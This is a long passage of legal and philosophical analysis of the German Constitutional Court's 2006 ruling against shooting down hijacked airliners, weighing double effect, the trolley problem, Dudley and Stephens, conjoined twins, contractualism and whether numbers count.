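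Reimer gives two legal reasons for ranking the duty not to kill above the duty to protect. First, the wording of the Basic Law emphasizes rights against the state and states the inviolability of dignity more categorically than the duty to protect it. Second, a right against the state applies directly and has a clear consequence, whereas someone must work out what a duty to protect requires. He limits the ranking to cases where the same right is at stake on both sides. In an abortion case, protecting life can prevail over a different right, but when lives are at stake on both sides, the state may not kill.

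Supporters of the statute had a loose precedent. In 1977 the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped the employers' leader Hanns Martin Schleyer and demanded the release of prisoners. The court refused to order the government to meet the demand, even though Schleyer's life depended on it. Some lawyers concluded that the government may decide as it sees fit whenever it must choose between one life and another.

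Reimer rejects the comparison. The Schleyer judges wanted to preserve the government's freedom to decide under blackmail, but a hijacker who intends to crash the plane makes no demands. More importantly, the state itself would kill under § 14(3), whereas in 1977 only the terrorists would kill and the state could at most be blamed for failing to prevent it.

The judges' point that the state also owes protection to the passengers is weaker than it looks. Reimer notes that a duty to protect extends only as far as protection is possible. If the state can do nothing to save the passengers, it is doubtful that their claim to protection can cancel the claim of the people below, so the argument has to rest on the ban on killing alone.

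The judges' answer also depends on their earlier finding about dignity. They say that the state may use only constitutional means, and that shooting is unconstitutional because it treats the passengers as objects. Anyone who denies that it does so has no reason to accept the conclusion and can again appeal to the duty to protect. Reimer's ranking of the two duties is less open to this objection because it rests on the difference between killing and failing to save and does not depend on the object formula.

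### Aircraft with only attackers or nobody aboard

The judges found that force aimed only at the attackers does not violate their dignity. When the state shoots down people who set out to crash an aircraft into others, it holds them responsible for their choice, which in the judges' view respects their standing as subjects. The attackers, unlike the passengers, can also save themselves at any moment by turning away or landing. Reimer sees the same reasoning behind police laws that let an officer shoot a hostage-taker dead as a last resort.

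If an attacker ignores the warnings, any remaining doubt about the motive counts against the attacker, who created it and could remove it. This argument appeals to "self-determined conduct", so it works well for a determined terrorist but less well for the man in the Frankfurt motor glider, whom the judges themselves described as confused. The judges didn't discuss how disturbed a pilot would have to be before the pilot's conduct no longer counted as self-determined.

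Attackers still have a right to life, so the judges applied the proportionality test. Saving lives is a weighty enough aim, shooting down the aircraft can help achieve it, and once warnings have failed there may be no milder means that is equally effective. The harm is also proportionate, because the attackers created the danger and the people in the target area usually can't escape. But the state also has to protect people on the ground who might be hit by wreckage, and whoever gives the order must take them into account.

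The judges thought the answer obvious for an aircraft with nobody on board. The older official translation calls such an aircraft "pilotless", and the Federal Constitutional Court's newer one calls it "unmanned". With either word, the reasoning does not cover an occupied aircraft that flies itself.

### What the judges left open

The judges left open the question of criminal liability. They also limited their ruling to operations "of a non-warlike nature" and did not decide whether citizens might have to give their lives when an attack aims to destroy the state itself. But they held that the incidents covered by the act are not attacks of that kind, even when the hijackers have political motives.

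Politicians soon tried to use the exception for war. The interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, proposed treating a terrorist hijacking as a "quasi state of defence", so that the law of war would apply and shooting down the aircraft would supposedly be lawful. The monthly Blätter objected that the court had already settled the question. The judges had left war aside, but they had treated attacks like those of 11 September as a matter for the police, and it is hard to see how a minister could make such an attack a war by renaming it.

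### How lawyers and politicians reacted

The ruling divided German legal scholars. Lepsius welcomed it as a defence of individual liberty after a run of security laws, and praised the judges for refusing to lower constitutional standards in an emergency. Reimer approved on more philosophical grounds, arguing that a state under the rule of law has to limit itself and may not answer someone else's wrong with a wrong of its own. *Shooting Down Hijacked Aeroplanes?*, an early discussion in the journal European Public Law, treated the decision as remarkable but questioned how far law can regulate such emergencies at all.

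Josef Isensee, one of Germany's best-known constitutional lawyers, criticized the ruling most harshly. He accused the judges of considering only the dignity of the people in the aircraft and ignoring that of the people below. In his view, the ruling gives hijackers something like safe conduct and forces the state to stand by when its citizens need it most, while allowing it to feel innocent. Clemens Binninger, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, said more mildly that the ruling could mean having to watch an aircraft fly into a building, according to a report of a discussion in the Humanistische Union's *Auf den Boden der Tatsachen zurückgeholt*. His Social Democrat colleague Frank Hofmann was upset by the suggestion that he, as a legislator, had disregarded the passengers' dignity.

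Isensee's charge is partly unfair, because the state may still warn people, clear buildings, escort the aircraft and try to force it down. Reimer suggests that terrorists might come to prefer Germany as a target if it cannot lawfully shoot, and that it should therefore take more precautions of other kinds. He mentions stricter searches, stronger cockpit doors and remote controls that someone could activate during a hijacking.

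None of this helps once an airliner is minutes from a full building and the hijackers ignore every warning. In that case the ruling requires the state to let people die whom it could have saved. The judges accepted this because they held the state to a stricter standard when it kills people than when it fails to save them. Isensee thought the state exists above all to keep its citizens safe, so he saw the same result as a failure of its most basic task.

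## Whether the passengers are killed as a means

The Federal Constitutional Court wrote in a single sentence that the passengers "are killed as a means to save others", and that the state denies their value "by unilaterally deciding whether they will live". These are different objections, because someone can decide whether another person lives without using that person's death for anything. The claim about means is hard to defend as a description of what happens when the aircraft is shot down.

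To use people as a means, in the ordinary sense, is to get something out of them, as a surgeon does when he kills a patient for his organs. A fighter pilot who shoots down a hijacked plane needs nothing from the passengers or crew. If the hijackers were the only people aboard, the same missile would save the same 1,000 people in the building, and the judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane like that.

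Müller, in *Identifying German Legal Approaches to Terror*, makes the point with two well-known thought experiments. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In one version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to throw a fat man in front of it. Surveys show that most people would divert the trolley but would not throw the man. Throwing the man works only because his body stops the trolley, whereas diverting it would save the five even if the side track were empty.

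Müller takes the comparison with the aircraft from Kai Möller, a legal theorist at the London School of Economics. On this view the passengers resemble the person on the side track, because their presence is a reason against a rescue that would otherwise be fine, but the rescue does not depend on it. Möller (2010), in *The right to life between absolute and proportional protection*, concludes that the judgment does little to explain why any right should be absolute, and that the right to life is absolute less often than people assume. A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *Kant and shooting down hijacked airliners* (2011) put the objection more bluntly, writing that the passengers "aren't being used".

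### Double effect

Even if the deaths are a side effect, the shot may still be wrong. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, sets out when a person may do something that foreseeably kills the innocent. Beestermöller (2005), in *Ist im Krieg gegen Terrorismus alles erlaubt?*, applied it to the Aviation Security Act a year before the judges ruled. He lists five conditions, which the standard case meets or fails as follows:

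1. **The death is a side effect of something the agent may aim at.** Stopping the aircraft is a permissible aim. Whether the deaths are only a side effect of it is the disputed point.
2. **Both effects come from the act together,** so that the good one does not come about through the bad one. The people in the building live because the aircraft never reaches them. The passengers' deaths do nothing for them.
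3. **No less troubling way of achieving the aim exists.** The fighters have already tried to warn the aircraft and turn it away.
4. **The good is in proportion to the harm.** Saving 1,000 people at the cost of 150 passes, provided that anyone may compare lives in this way.
5. **The agent acts only for the sake of the good effect** and accepts the bad one with regret. A minister who wishes the cabin were empty meets this condition.

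Beestermöller grants nearly all of this and still thinks the doctrine does not justify the shot. In his example of a permissible killing, the authorities can stop a terrorist only by blowing him up, and they know that splinters will kill a child playing nearby. The doctrine allows this because the child's death is separate from the terrorist's. But someone who shoots down an airliner kills hijackers and passengers together, in a single effect. He compares this to blowing up a house and its residents because soldiers are in the cellar.

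He has doubts about the doctrine of double effect, and wonders whether it respects the value of each life. But he regards it as the most permissive principle available, so if it cannot justify shooting down the aircraft, he sees no other principle that could.

### How close the killing is to the hit

Beestermöller's objection concerns a known weakness in the doctrine, usually called the problem of closeness. Philippa Foot described it in 1967 with a story about cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the cave's mouth. They have a stick of dynamite, and could say that they mean only to blow him to pieces and that his death is a further effect they regret, but nobody would accept this. If an agent could describe any killing so narrowly, the doctrine would forbid almost nothing, so its defenders usually add that some effects are so close to what a person intends that they cannot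 count as unintended.

Beestermöller thinks the passengers' deaths are that close because one act kills everyone at once, but this is nearly true of his own example, in which a single charge kills the terrorist and the child. A passenger in the last row may well sit further from the hijackers in the cockpit than the child stands from the terrorist. The pilot also shoots to stop the aircraft, whereas Beestermöller treats the hijackers' deaths as the purpose of the shot. If everyone on board, including the hijackers, somehow survived the crash, the people in the building would be just as safe.

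Hitting an airliner and killing its occupants are also separate events, unlike blowing a man to pieces and killing him. In April 1978 a Soviet fighter fired on a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace. The airliner's pilot landed on a frozen lake, and all but two of the people on board survived. A hijacker who intends to crash would not try to land, and the judges were right that people on a renegade aircraft would die in virtually all cases. But the minister's knowledge that the passengers will almost certainly die doesn't by itself make their deaths intended rather than foreseen.

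Some philosophers think this inquiry is a mistake. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Self-Defense* (1991), finds it absurd that a bomber pilot should examine his own intentions to settle whether he may drop his bombs. Her point has some force here. Suppose two pilots fire identical missiles at the same airliner, and one is secretly pleased because an enemy of his is on board. He is the worse man, but it would be odd for the law to forbid his shot and allow the other pilot's. A shoot-down also involves a minister, a general, a controller and a pilot, whose intentions may differ.

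### Using people and removing them

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem of closeness in a 1989 paper on double effect. He asks whether the agent means to involve the victims in something because their involvement serves a purpose, which can be true even if the agent has no interest in their deaths. The cavers plainly do this, since the man's body is the thing they have to move. Quinn calls it direct agency, and he divides it in two:

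- In *opportunistic* agency, the agent profits from the victim's presence. A terror bomber who kills civilians to make their government surrender needs civilians to kill.
- In *eliminative* agency, the victim is in the way, and the agent acts to remove an obstacle or a threat. The cavers would have been better off if the fat man had stayed at home.

Quinn thinks eliminative and opportunistic agency are both harder to justify than harm that merely accompanies an act. He thinks opportunistic agency is the worse of the two because it treats people as if they were there for the agent's purposes.

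The passengers stand between the state and a safe outcome, at least legally, but they are not obstacles to the missile, because nobody has to remove them before it can work. By contrast, a police marksman removes an obstacle when he shoots a hostage in the leg so that the hostage drops and exposes the gunman behind him. On Quinn's test, the passengers belong with the neighbours of a munitions factory whom a bomber expects to kill in the explosion. An essay published by E-IR, a website on international relations, relies on this comparison and quotes Quinn's remark that such a bomber "can honestly deny that their involvement in the explosion is anything to his purpose".

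If anyone uses the passengers as a means, it is the hijackers. They benefit from having passengers aboard because a minister would be more reluctant to order a full airliner shot down than an empty one.

The E-IR essay also raises a worry about its own conclusion. Acting exactly as one would if the cabin were empty can look like giving no weight to the passengers. This is worse when the victims are particular people who will almost certainly die than when a bombing puts a scattered population at some risk. The essay answers that a very destructive weapon is reason enough to fire anyway. That may be a good argument for shooting, but it leaves open whether the passengers have a complaint, and the Court's defenders can build on that complaint.

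### Are the passengers part of the weapon?

Josef Isensee, the ruling's harshest critic, revived one of the arguments for the law that the judges had rejected. He wrote that the uninvolved passengers had in reality become part of the attack. If he was right, the state would be defending the building against the passengers as well as the hijackers, and would not need to show that the passengers' deaths were a side effect.

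Philosophers have taken a version of this idea seriously, though it sounds callous. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines that someone throws an innocent person down a well at you. The person will survive the fall but crush you unless you fire your ray gun. Nozick calls such a person an innocent threat and suspects that the usual ban on violence against innocent people applies differently to them. In a similar case from Thomson, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff towards your deckchair, and you can deflect him to his death by shifting your awning. She thinks you may, because he is about to kill you and you have a right that he not do so, even though he is blameless and has no control over his fall. Other philosophers, notably Michael Otsuka, reply that a falling man is no more responsible than a bystander and that you may not kill either of them.

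The dispute matters for the aircraft only if the passengers resemble the falling man, and they mostly don't. The falling man's own body will kill you, whereas the threat to the building is an aircraft full of fuel, flown by someone else. Pawlik (2022), in *El § 14, párr. 3, de la Ley de Seguridad Aérea*, a Spanish translation of an article from 2004, notes that a lone terrorist who seizes a cargo aircraft with a crew of two is just as dangerous to the people below as one who seizes a full airliner of the same size. The weight of 150 people and their luggage might add 15 tonnes to the impact, but nobody would order the aircraft shot down because of that.

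Pawlik answers a legal form of the argument. Some lawyers saw a model for the aircraft case in a German statute that allows soldiers guarding the armed forces' own personnel and installations, in some circumstances, to fire into a violent crowd even though they will probably endanger bystanders. Pawlik replies that people in a crowd bear more responsibility than other bystanders because their presence makes the crowd more dangerous, even if they are not violent themselves. The hostages in an airliner add nothing to the danger and are the people most exposed to it. Taferner likewise sees no reason to depart from the ordinary rules of self-defence, which allow force only against an attacker, when the passengers are in the situation by accident.

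The judges object that this view turns the victims into things. That is a fair objection to calling them a "component", but it works less well against Thomson, who never denies that the falling man is a person and still thinks you may kill him. Pawlik's reply, that the passengers are not what endangers the building, is better because it disputes the facts the argument relies on.

Nozick's category of "innocent shields" fits the passengers better. If attackers strap innocent people to the front of a tank, those people threaten no one, but nobody can hit the tank without hitting them. Nozick leaves open whether a defender may fire, and asks whether, if so, the people strapped to the tank may shoot back in self-defence. The German debate raises the same question in law. If a statute makes shooting down the aircraft lawful, the passengers have to tolerate it, and anyone on board who could deflect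 the missile would have no right to do so.

A hostage in a gunman's grip is also a shield, and German police law deals with this case directly. Pawlik cites a model police statute that lets officers endanger bystanders if firing is the only way to avert an immediate danger to life. Read literally, it would let them shoot to save one person even if this put an uninvolved person at risk. He argues that this reading would clash with the rest of police law, under which the police may call on someone who has not caused a danger only if helping involves no considerable danger to that person. Citizens normally meet their responsibility for each other by paying taxes. If the police demand a special sacrifice from someone, the public has to compensate that person afterwards, which is impossible if the sacrifice is their life.

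The usual hostage rescue also differs from the shoot-down in whom it benefits. An officer who fires at a hostage-taker is normally trying to save the hostage, who may be hit but has a chance of surviving. Shooting down the aircraft kills the passengers and can only help other people.

### Deciding over someone's life

The best defence of the judges is to drop the claim that the passengers' deaths are useful and rely on the judges' second accusation, that the passengers are "at the one-sided disposal of the state" (Müller's translation). Lepsius reads the ruling in roughly this way. He says that the statute treats the passengers as part of the aircraft and counts their deaths as unavoidable damage, and so turns them into things and strips them of legal protection. "Unavoidable damage" describes a side effect, so on his reading the state can violate someone's dignity even if it gains nothing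 from their death.

The critics' main argument is that the state is not using the passengers, because it would shoot down the aircraft even if it were empty. A defender of the Court can reply that the shot is wrong for that very reason, since the state treats an aircraft carrying 150 people as it would treat an empty one. The hijackers at least receive a warning and can save themselves by turning away. The state addresses nothing to the passengers, who have made no choice that explains why they should die.

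The answer goes a little too far. § 14(3) took some account of the passengers, since it let the minister give the order only if nothing else would work, and a minister might agonise over them and still give it. But taking people's interests very seriously doesn't give anyone the authority to decide that they must die for others, and Pawlik's argument from police law suggests that the state has no such authority. This objection concerns the state's authority and doesn't depend on how the missile saves the building.

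Reinhard Merkel, a legal philosopher in Hamburg, had made a related charge in the newspaper Die Zeit in July 2004, before the act was in force. According to Beestermöller, Merkel argued that the bill would let the state expel people from the protection of the law, but he sought an exception for terrorism that threatened the survival of the state's legal power. Beestermöller objected that any of us could end up on such an aircraft, so a rule that expels its passengers expels everyone. Müller cites Merkel's *§ 14 Abs. 3 Luftsicherheitsgesetz* (2007) in connection with the view that a state which cannot satisfy both duties must refrain from killing. Dorf on Law's *Defending the Indefensible* (2006) defends the ruling by arguing that the wrong lies in making such killings normal through legislation, and that an official who decides to shoot ought to "confront her own conscience and face the consequences".

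Not all critics of the means argument want to restore the power to shoot down hijacked passenger aircraft. Müller thinks the judges stretched a guarantee that its drafters meant to prohibit humiliating treatment such as torture, but he would still permit a shoot-down only if the crash were imminent and absolutely certain. Hörnle (2007) argues in *Hijacked Airplanes* that a private person who brought the aircraft down would commit a wrong that the law should excuse, but that officials also owe protection to the people on the ground. She thinks that because the rights of those people conflict with the passengers' rights, and no argument about rights can settle the matter, officials may save the greater number.

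One objection to the defence from one-sided disposal is that the people in the building are as blameless as the passengers and have no more say in what happens. A defender has to reply that the hijackers, not the state, decide whether the people in the building live, which again makes the argument depend on the difference between killing and failing to save. Müller also points out that the judges' reasoning seems to forbid any attack in war that foreseeably kills civilians, though German constitutional law accepts some such deaths.

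It would also make it wrong to divert the trolley, since whoever pulls the lever decides that one person will die without asking him. German criminal lawyers largely accept this. In their version of the case, which Hans Welzel published in 1951, a railwayman switches a runaway goods train away from a crowded passenger train and into a group of track workers. On the prevailing view he acts unlawfully, though a court might excuse him. Most people in the surveys would pull the lever. Anyone who agrees with them but thinks the fighter must not shoot needs a reason that applies to the aircraft and not to the trolley.

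## Passengers who would die anyway, consent and numbers

The worker on the side track would have gone home that evening if nobody had touched the lever. The passengers in the standard case will be dead within minutes whatever the minister decides. That makes it easier to justify shooting down the aircraft than diverting the trolley, and it gives supporters of the shot their best argument:

1. If the pilot holds fire, the 150 innocent people on board and the 1,000 in the building all die.
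2. If the pilot shoots, only the people on board die.
3. The shot therefore costs each passenger a few minutes and gives 1,000 people the rest of their lives.
4. It is permissible to kill people who lose so little if nothing else will save others who would lose decades.

The federal government used a version of this argument to defend the statute. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the government said that the state could act to the detriment of people who "cannot be saved anyway" if this was the only way to save anyone. A Crooked Timber post on the ruling says that Kantians who reject this reasoning even for passengers with minutes to live come across as "slightly unhinged", but it is at least as critical of the utilitarians.

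### Testing the premises

Whoever gives the order has to predict that the passengers would die anyway, and the judges doubted that officials could usually do so reliably. Supporters also have to assume that the wreckage will not kill people on the ground. The Bundestag told the judges that a minister would probably order an airliner shot down only if there was some likelihood that nobody except those on board would die.

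The claim that passengers lose only minutes depends heavily on the first prediction. If a passenger has a 1% chance of surviving the hijacking and would then live another 40 years, shooting down the aircraft shortens her life by nearly five months on average.

The judges' other reply applies even if the prediction is certain. They held that the constitution protects everyone's life and dignity equally, however long they have left. The complainants had argued that the act let a minister treat people with little time left as having less value or none. The judges were right to reject the idea that such people matter less. Under ordinary criminal law, too, a nurse who poisons a patient with an hour to live commits murder. But a supporter of shooting the plane down can accept all this and still argue that the passengers, who matter as much as anyone else, lose very little.

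A better objection is that a small loss does not make killing permissible in other cases. Suppose a patient will die in an hour, by which time her organs will be useless, and a surgeon could save five people by killing her now. Hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may do it. So the fourth premise is false as it stands, and supporters have to limit it to cases where the killer doesn't use the victim and the same danger threatens everyone.

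The narrower premise is more plausible. In 1985 the climber Simon Yates was holding his injured partner, Joe Simpson, on a rope over an edge in the Peruvian Andes and was slowly being dragged off the mountain. He cut the rope, and Simpson has always defended the decision. If Yates had held on, both men would probably have died. But unlike the passengers, Simpson was himself the source of the danger, because his weight was pulling Yates down. He was also not doomed, since he fell into a crevasse, survived and crawled back to camp.

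Sometimes it matters that the victim would otherwise have suffered something worse. Frances Kamm calls one such case "secondary permissibility", and *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary* illustrates it with a trolley heading for five people. You may turn the trolley onto a track where it kills one person. If you can't turn it, you may not throw that person in front of it to save the five, even if this would only paralyse them. But if you can do either, you may throw them, because that spares them a death you would have been allowed to cause. This reasoning doesn't apply to the minister's case, because nobody was allowed to cause the death that the passengers would otherwise suffer.

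### Jim, the cabin boy and the twins

Philosophers and judges have considered several similar cases. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams imagines that a traveller called Jim walks into a South American town square where soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives chosen at random. The captain offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one captive himself. If Jim accepts, the other 19 go free. If he declines, a soldier called Pedro shoots all 20. Williams criticised utilitarianism, but he thought utilitarians were probably right that Jim should shoot. He objected that they reached this answer too easily because they gave no weight to the fact that Jim himself would be the killer.

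Jim's case resembles the aircraft case in that everyone dies if he does nothing. But the captain's offer raises each captive's chance of living from zero to 19 in 20, and the captives are begging Jim to accept. Shooting down the aircraft gives the passengers no chance of living. A closer match would be a case in which the captain names the one man Jim must shoot. That man gains nothing if Jim accepts and may well beg him to refuse.

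Jim is also a visitor with no responsibility for the town. Williams thought people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, a set of lecture handouts, questions whether it should matter so much whose project causes the harm, and asks whether the duty to relieve a famine depends on whether drought or corruption caused it. Whatever the answer for Jim, a defence minister can't treat the hijackers' plan as somebody else's responsibility, because protecting the people in the building is part of the minister's job.

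English judges considered a real case in 1884, The Queen v Dudley and Stephens. Four crew members from a wrecked yacht had been adrift in a dinghy for almost three weeks with hardly any food or water. Tom Dudley, with Edwin Stephens's agreement, killed the cabin boy, 17-year-old Richard Parker, who was already very ill. The three survivors ate him, and a ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that he would probably have died before them. The judges still convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder. Lord Coleridge asked how anyone could measure the comparative value of lives, and pointed out that the men had picked the weakest. The Crown commuted their death sentences to six months in prison.

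Dudley and Stephens is a difficult precedent for supporters of shooting down a hijacked aircraft, because the judges did not accept as a defence that Parker would probably have died anyway. But the sailors needed his body for food, chose him from among four people and acted to save their own lives. None of this applies to a minister who orders a shoot-down, since the minister doesn't choose who is on the aircraft and gains nothing from the passengers' deaths personally. Schultz (2017) considers the case alongside President Bush's order to shoot down hijacked aircraft and concludes that the order was right on religious, legal and practical grounds.

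In Re A (2000, reported in 2001), the English Court of Appeal did allow doctors to kill someone, one of two conjoined twins known as Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on Jodie's blood supply, and without an operation both would have died within months. Separating them would certainly kill Mary, but Jodie had good prospects of a healthy life, as one of the judges later explained (Brooke (2015), in *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case*). The parents, who were devout Roman Catholics, refused consent, but the court overruled them and Jodie survived the operation.

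The three judges gave different reasons, which apply to the aircraft to different degrees:

- Lord Justice Ward thought that Mary was killing Jodie by drawing on her blood, so the doctors could come to Jodie's defence. The passengers are not killing anyone.
- Lord Justice Robert Walker thought that the surgeons would foresee Mary's death without intending it, and that her body had never been viable on its own, as e-lawresources' *Re A (conjoined twins)* shows. The passengers are healthy people who would live for decades if the hijackers changed their minds.
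- Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity. The act had to be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, go no further than reasonably necessary, and cause no disproportionate harm. He answered Lord Coleridge's question about choosing a victim by saying that Mary's own condition had already marked her out for an early death.

Brooke's reasoning is the most useful to supporters of the shot, who can say that the hijackers have already marked out the passengers for death. The English court also accepted a larger loss than the passengers', since Mary lost months of life rather than minutes. But the judges had medical evidence and several days of argument, and Brooke thought that a case like the twins' would not encourage people to claim exceptions for themselves. Even surgeons may be unable to rely on the decision now. Wheeler (2019), in *Separating conjoined twins*, argues that they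 might have to convince a jury that they had not committed murder or that they had a defence.

### What the passengers might have agreed to

The captives in Jim's case ask him to shoot, but nobody on a renegade aircraft has asked to be shot down. The federal government told the judges that people who fly must be aware of the danger. They are, but being aware of a danger is not the same as consenting to be killed, just as people who know that roads are dangerous have not agreed to be run over. The judges called presumed consent to a shoot-down a preposterous fiction.

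Criminal lawyers also use the term "presumed consent" for the rule that lets a surgeon operate on an unconscious patient who would probably want the operation. Korosec (2006), in *Shooting Down A Hijacked Civilian Aircraft*, uses German criminal law doctrine to argue that neither consent nor presumed consent can justify or excuse shooting down hijacked passengers. Unlike the operation, the missile would not benefit the passengers. Even if every passenger asked the pilot to fire, the pilot would need some other justification, because killing people at their own request is a crime in Germany.

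A stronger argument starts from what people would choose before anyone knew who would be on the aircraft and who would be in the building. Suppose an ordinary citizen has a yearly chance of 3 in 100 million of being on a renegade aircraft and 20 in 100 million of being in the building it is heading for. These figures are invented, but they have the same ratio as 150 to 1,000. If the state never shoots, the citizen's yearly risk of dying in such an attack is 23 in 100 million. If it always shoots, the risk is 3 in 100 million. An airline pilot who never goes near a tall building might face a risk of 60 in 100 million under either policy, and so has no reason to object. As long as the passengers are doomed anyway, a policy of shooting lowers the risk for most people and raises it for nobody.

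However, the same reasoning also supports killing people who would otherwise live. *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2022) describes three people shut in suitcases, two on a trolley track and one on a footbridge above it. Nobody knows who is where. Toppling the suitcase off the bridge would kill the person inside but stop the trolley before it hit the other two. This would reduce each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three, so all three have reason to want you to do it. *Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare 2016) argues that in such cases we should do what is best in expectation for everyone. But a hospital could use the same argument to defend a lottery that picks healthy people to be killed for their organs, provided it saved enough patients.

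Most people become much less willing once they know who will die. If everyone can see that Anna is in the suitcase on the bridge, toppling it raises her risk of death from zero to certainty, and she can reasonably refuse. In Kowalczyk's combination of the two situations, you start pushing at noon, when nobody knows who is where, and everyone peeks out at one o'clock, before the suitcase falls. If you act only when it is in everyone's interest, you will start at noon and stop at one. The two people on the track still die, and you have frightened the third without helping anyone.

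A shoot-down law has the same two stages. Parliament passes it when nobody knows who will be on the aircraft, but by the time the minister gives the order, the passengers know they are on it. Thomson once argued that you may kill someone if doing so was at an earlier point to the advantage of everyone in the group, and the only change since then is that we know who the victim is. Kowalczyk objects that whether a killing is permissible would then depend on what people knew decades ago, with no obvious limit on how far back to look. He thinks such compromises fail and that we should give up the special ban on killing instead.

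Applying Thomson's exception to aircraft also raises a more practical problem. The passengers on the Air India flight that NATO suspected in March 2017 were travelling from India to London and spent about an hour over Germany. They might have been aboard a renegade aircraft there, but most of them would rarely have been on the ground beneath one. A German policy of shooting down such aircraft would therefore have protected them much less than it protected someone working in a Frankfurt tower.

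Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, explains more precisely why a benefit expected beforehand doesn't settle what is permissible later. He builds on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the view that an act is right if it can be justified to each person individually. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus threatens to kill a million children. One vaccine has a 0.1% chance of failing for each child. A second is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names are known. The expected death toll is the same, but Frick thinks only the first vaccine can be justified to every child, because it gives each of them a 99.9% chance of benefiting.

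Frick also tests a policy stage by stage, asking whether each act would be justifiable to each person given what people know at that point. A programme of forced medical experiments might lower everyone's risk of disease, but it fails this test because a doctor eventually has to experiment on a particular person who refuses. Similarly, the minister cannot rely on parliament's justification and has to justify the order to the people on the aircraft, who no longer have any chance of being among those it saves.

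Rüger doubts that knowing the victim's identity should matter so much. In one example, a villain will either shoot one hostage dead or permanently disfigure 25 others. If everyone knows who would be shot, contractualists save that person. If nobody knows which of the 26 it would be, the shooting gives each hostage slightly better prospects than the disfigurement, so Frick's view recommends letting the one die. It would certainly be absurd if a minister could justify shooting down an aircraft more easily by not asking for the passenger list. Frick's defenders can answer that the passengers know who they are even if the minister does not.

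Frick's test helps the passengers only if they might survive the hijacking. Each then stands to lose as much as anyone in the building, and the earlier bargain does not answer their complaint. If they are certain to die, each loses only a few minutes while the people below stand to lose decades, so the strongest complaint about lost life belongs to the people on the ground. Supporters then do not need hypothetical consent. The passengers would have to object that the state may not kill them however little they lose, which is the judges' position.

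### Whether the numbers count

The "doomed anyway" argument does not depend on there being 1,000 people in the building. If the only person inside is a caretaker, shooting the aircraft down still takes a few minutes of life from each of 150 passengers and gives the caretaker decades. Anyone who accepts the four premises should therefore be willing to kill 150 people to save one. Many who would fire in the standard case would hesitate here, which suggests that the number of people saved influences them more than the argument justifies.

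In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek denied that the larger number matters in itself. He imagined six people who will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. He argued that none of the five would lose more by dying than the one would, and that no one suffers all five deaths.

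Kamm and Scanlon reply that equal claims balance each other. If one person's life is at stake on each side, a coin toss is fair. If a second person joins one side and you still toss the coin, their presence makes no difference to your decision, as though their life did not count. Critics answer that this argument still adds claims together, though Rüger finds it highly plausible that two equal claims should beat one. Another reply is that if the six do not know which of them will need the whole supply, a rule of saving the five gives each a five in six chance of living, compared with one in two under Taurek's coin toss.

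Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, questions whether contractualists can limit the adding up of benefits and harms across people in the way they want. For example, airliners occasionally crash onto people who never fly, and a society that ignored how many people benefit from air travel would struggle to justify imposing even this small risk of death on them.

Taurek's view matters less if the passengers are doomed than if some might live. If the 150 will die anyway, the minister can save only the people on the ground and does not have to choose between the groups. If some passengers could survive, the minister has to choose, and defending the claim in *Hijacked Airplanes* that officials may save the greater number requires answering Taurek. It also requires justifying killing, because Taurek's example concerns only which of six people to rescue. Someone can think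 it right to give the drug to the five and still think it wrong to kill one person to save five.

### How large a toll would be enough

Many people who accept a ban on killing the innocent think a large enough disaster would override it. Philosophers call this threshold deontology. Robert Nozick left open whether "catastrophic moral horror" could justify violating people's rights. Frick makes a similar concession about rescue. In one of his cases, a mine owner can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on safety, which would cut the other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. With 100 other miners, Frick would rescue Jones. With 1,000, the owner could expect the safety work to prevent 20 deaths, and Frick accepts that at some number, which may be higher or lower than 20, the owner should fund the safety work instead. Rüger calls this ad hoc, since defenders of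 any theory can borrow from utilitarianism when they dislike their own theory's answer.

The threshold for shooting down the aircraft might be a ratio of people saved to passengers killed. In the standard case, the ratio is 6.7 to one, barely higher than the five to one for throwing the fat man in front of the trolley, which most people reject. If 150 passengers were heading for a stadium with 70,000 people inside, the ratio would be about 467 to one. A threshold of 100 to one would allow the shot in the stadium case but not in the standard case, where the building would need to hold 15,000 people to meet it.

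The threshold might instead be a fixed death toll, regardless of how many people are on board. A threshold of 10,000 would again permit the shot in the stadium case and forbid it in the standard case. It would also have forbidden shooting down the airliners on 11 September 2001, since the four attacks together killed far fewer than 10,000 people.

These calculations treat each passenger as losing a whole life. Someone who is sure the passengers are doomed can reasonably set a much lower threshold, and may think 1,000 people are easily enough. The disagreement about 150 against 1,000 is therefore partly about whether the passengers have any chance of surviving.

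Any exact threshold is also arbitrary. If it is 1,000 people, the pilot may not fire while 999 are in the building but may do so once one more person enters. Defenders can reply that many sensible distinctions are vague, and that people can recognise 70,000 deaths as a catastrophe without knowing exactly where a disaster becomes a catastrophe.

Public opinion gives only limited guidance. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Shooting down a hijacked plane to prevent worse* describes Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, in which a fighter pilot is tried for shooting down an airliner with 164 people on board to save 70,000 in a stadium. After a film version was shown on German television, 86.9% of the viewers who voted acquitted him, according to a University of Kent blog. But they were judging the pilot's guilt, not whether the state may authorise the shot. The play also has about 427 people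 in the stadium for each person on the plane, so the vote is weak evidence of opinion on the standard case.

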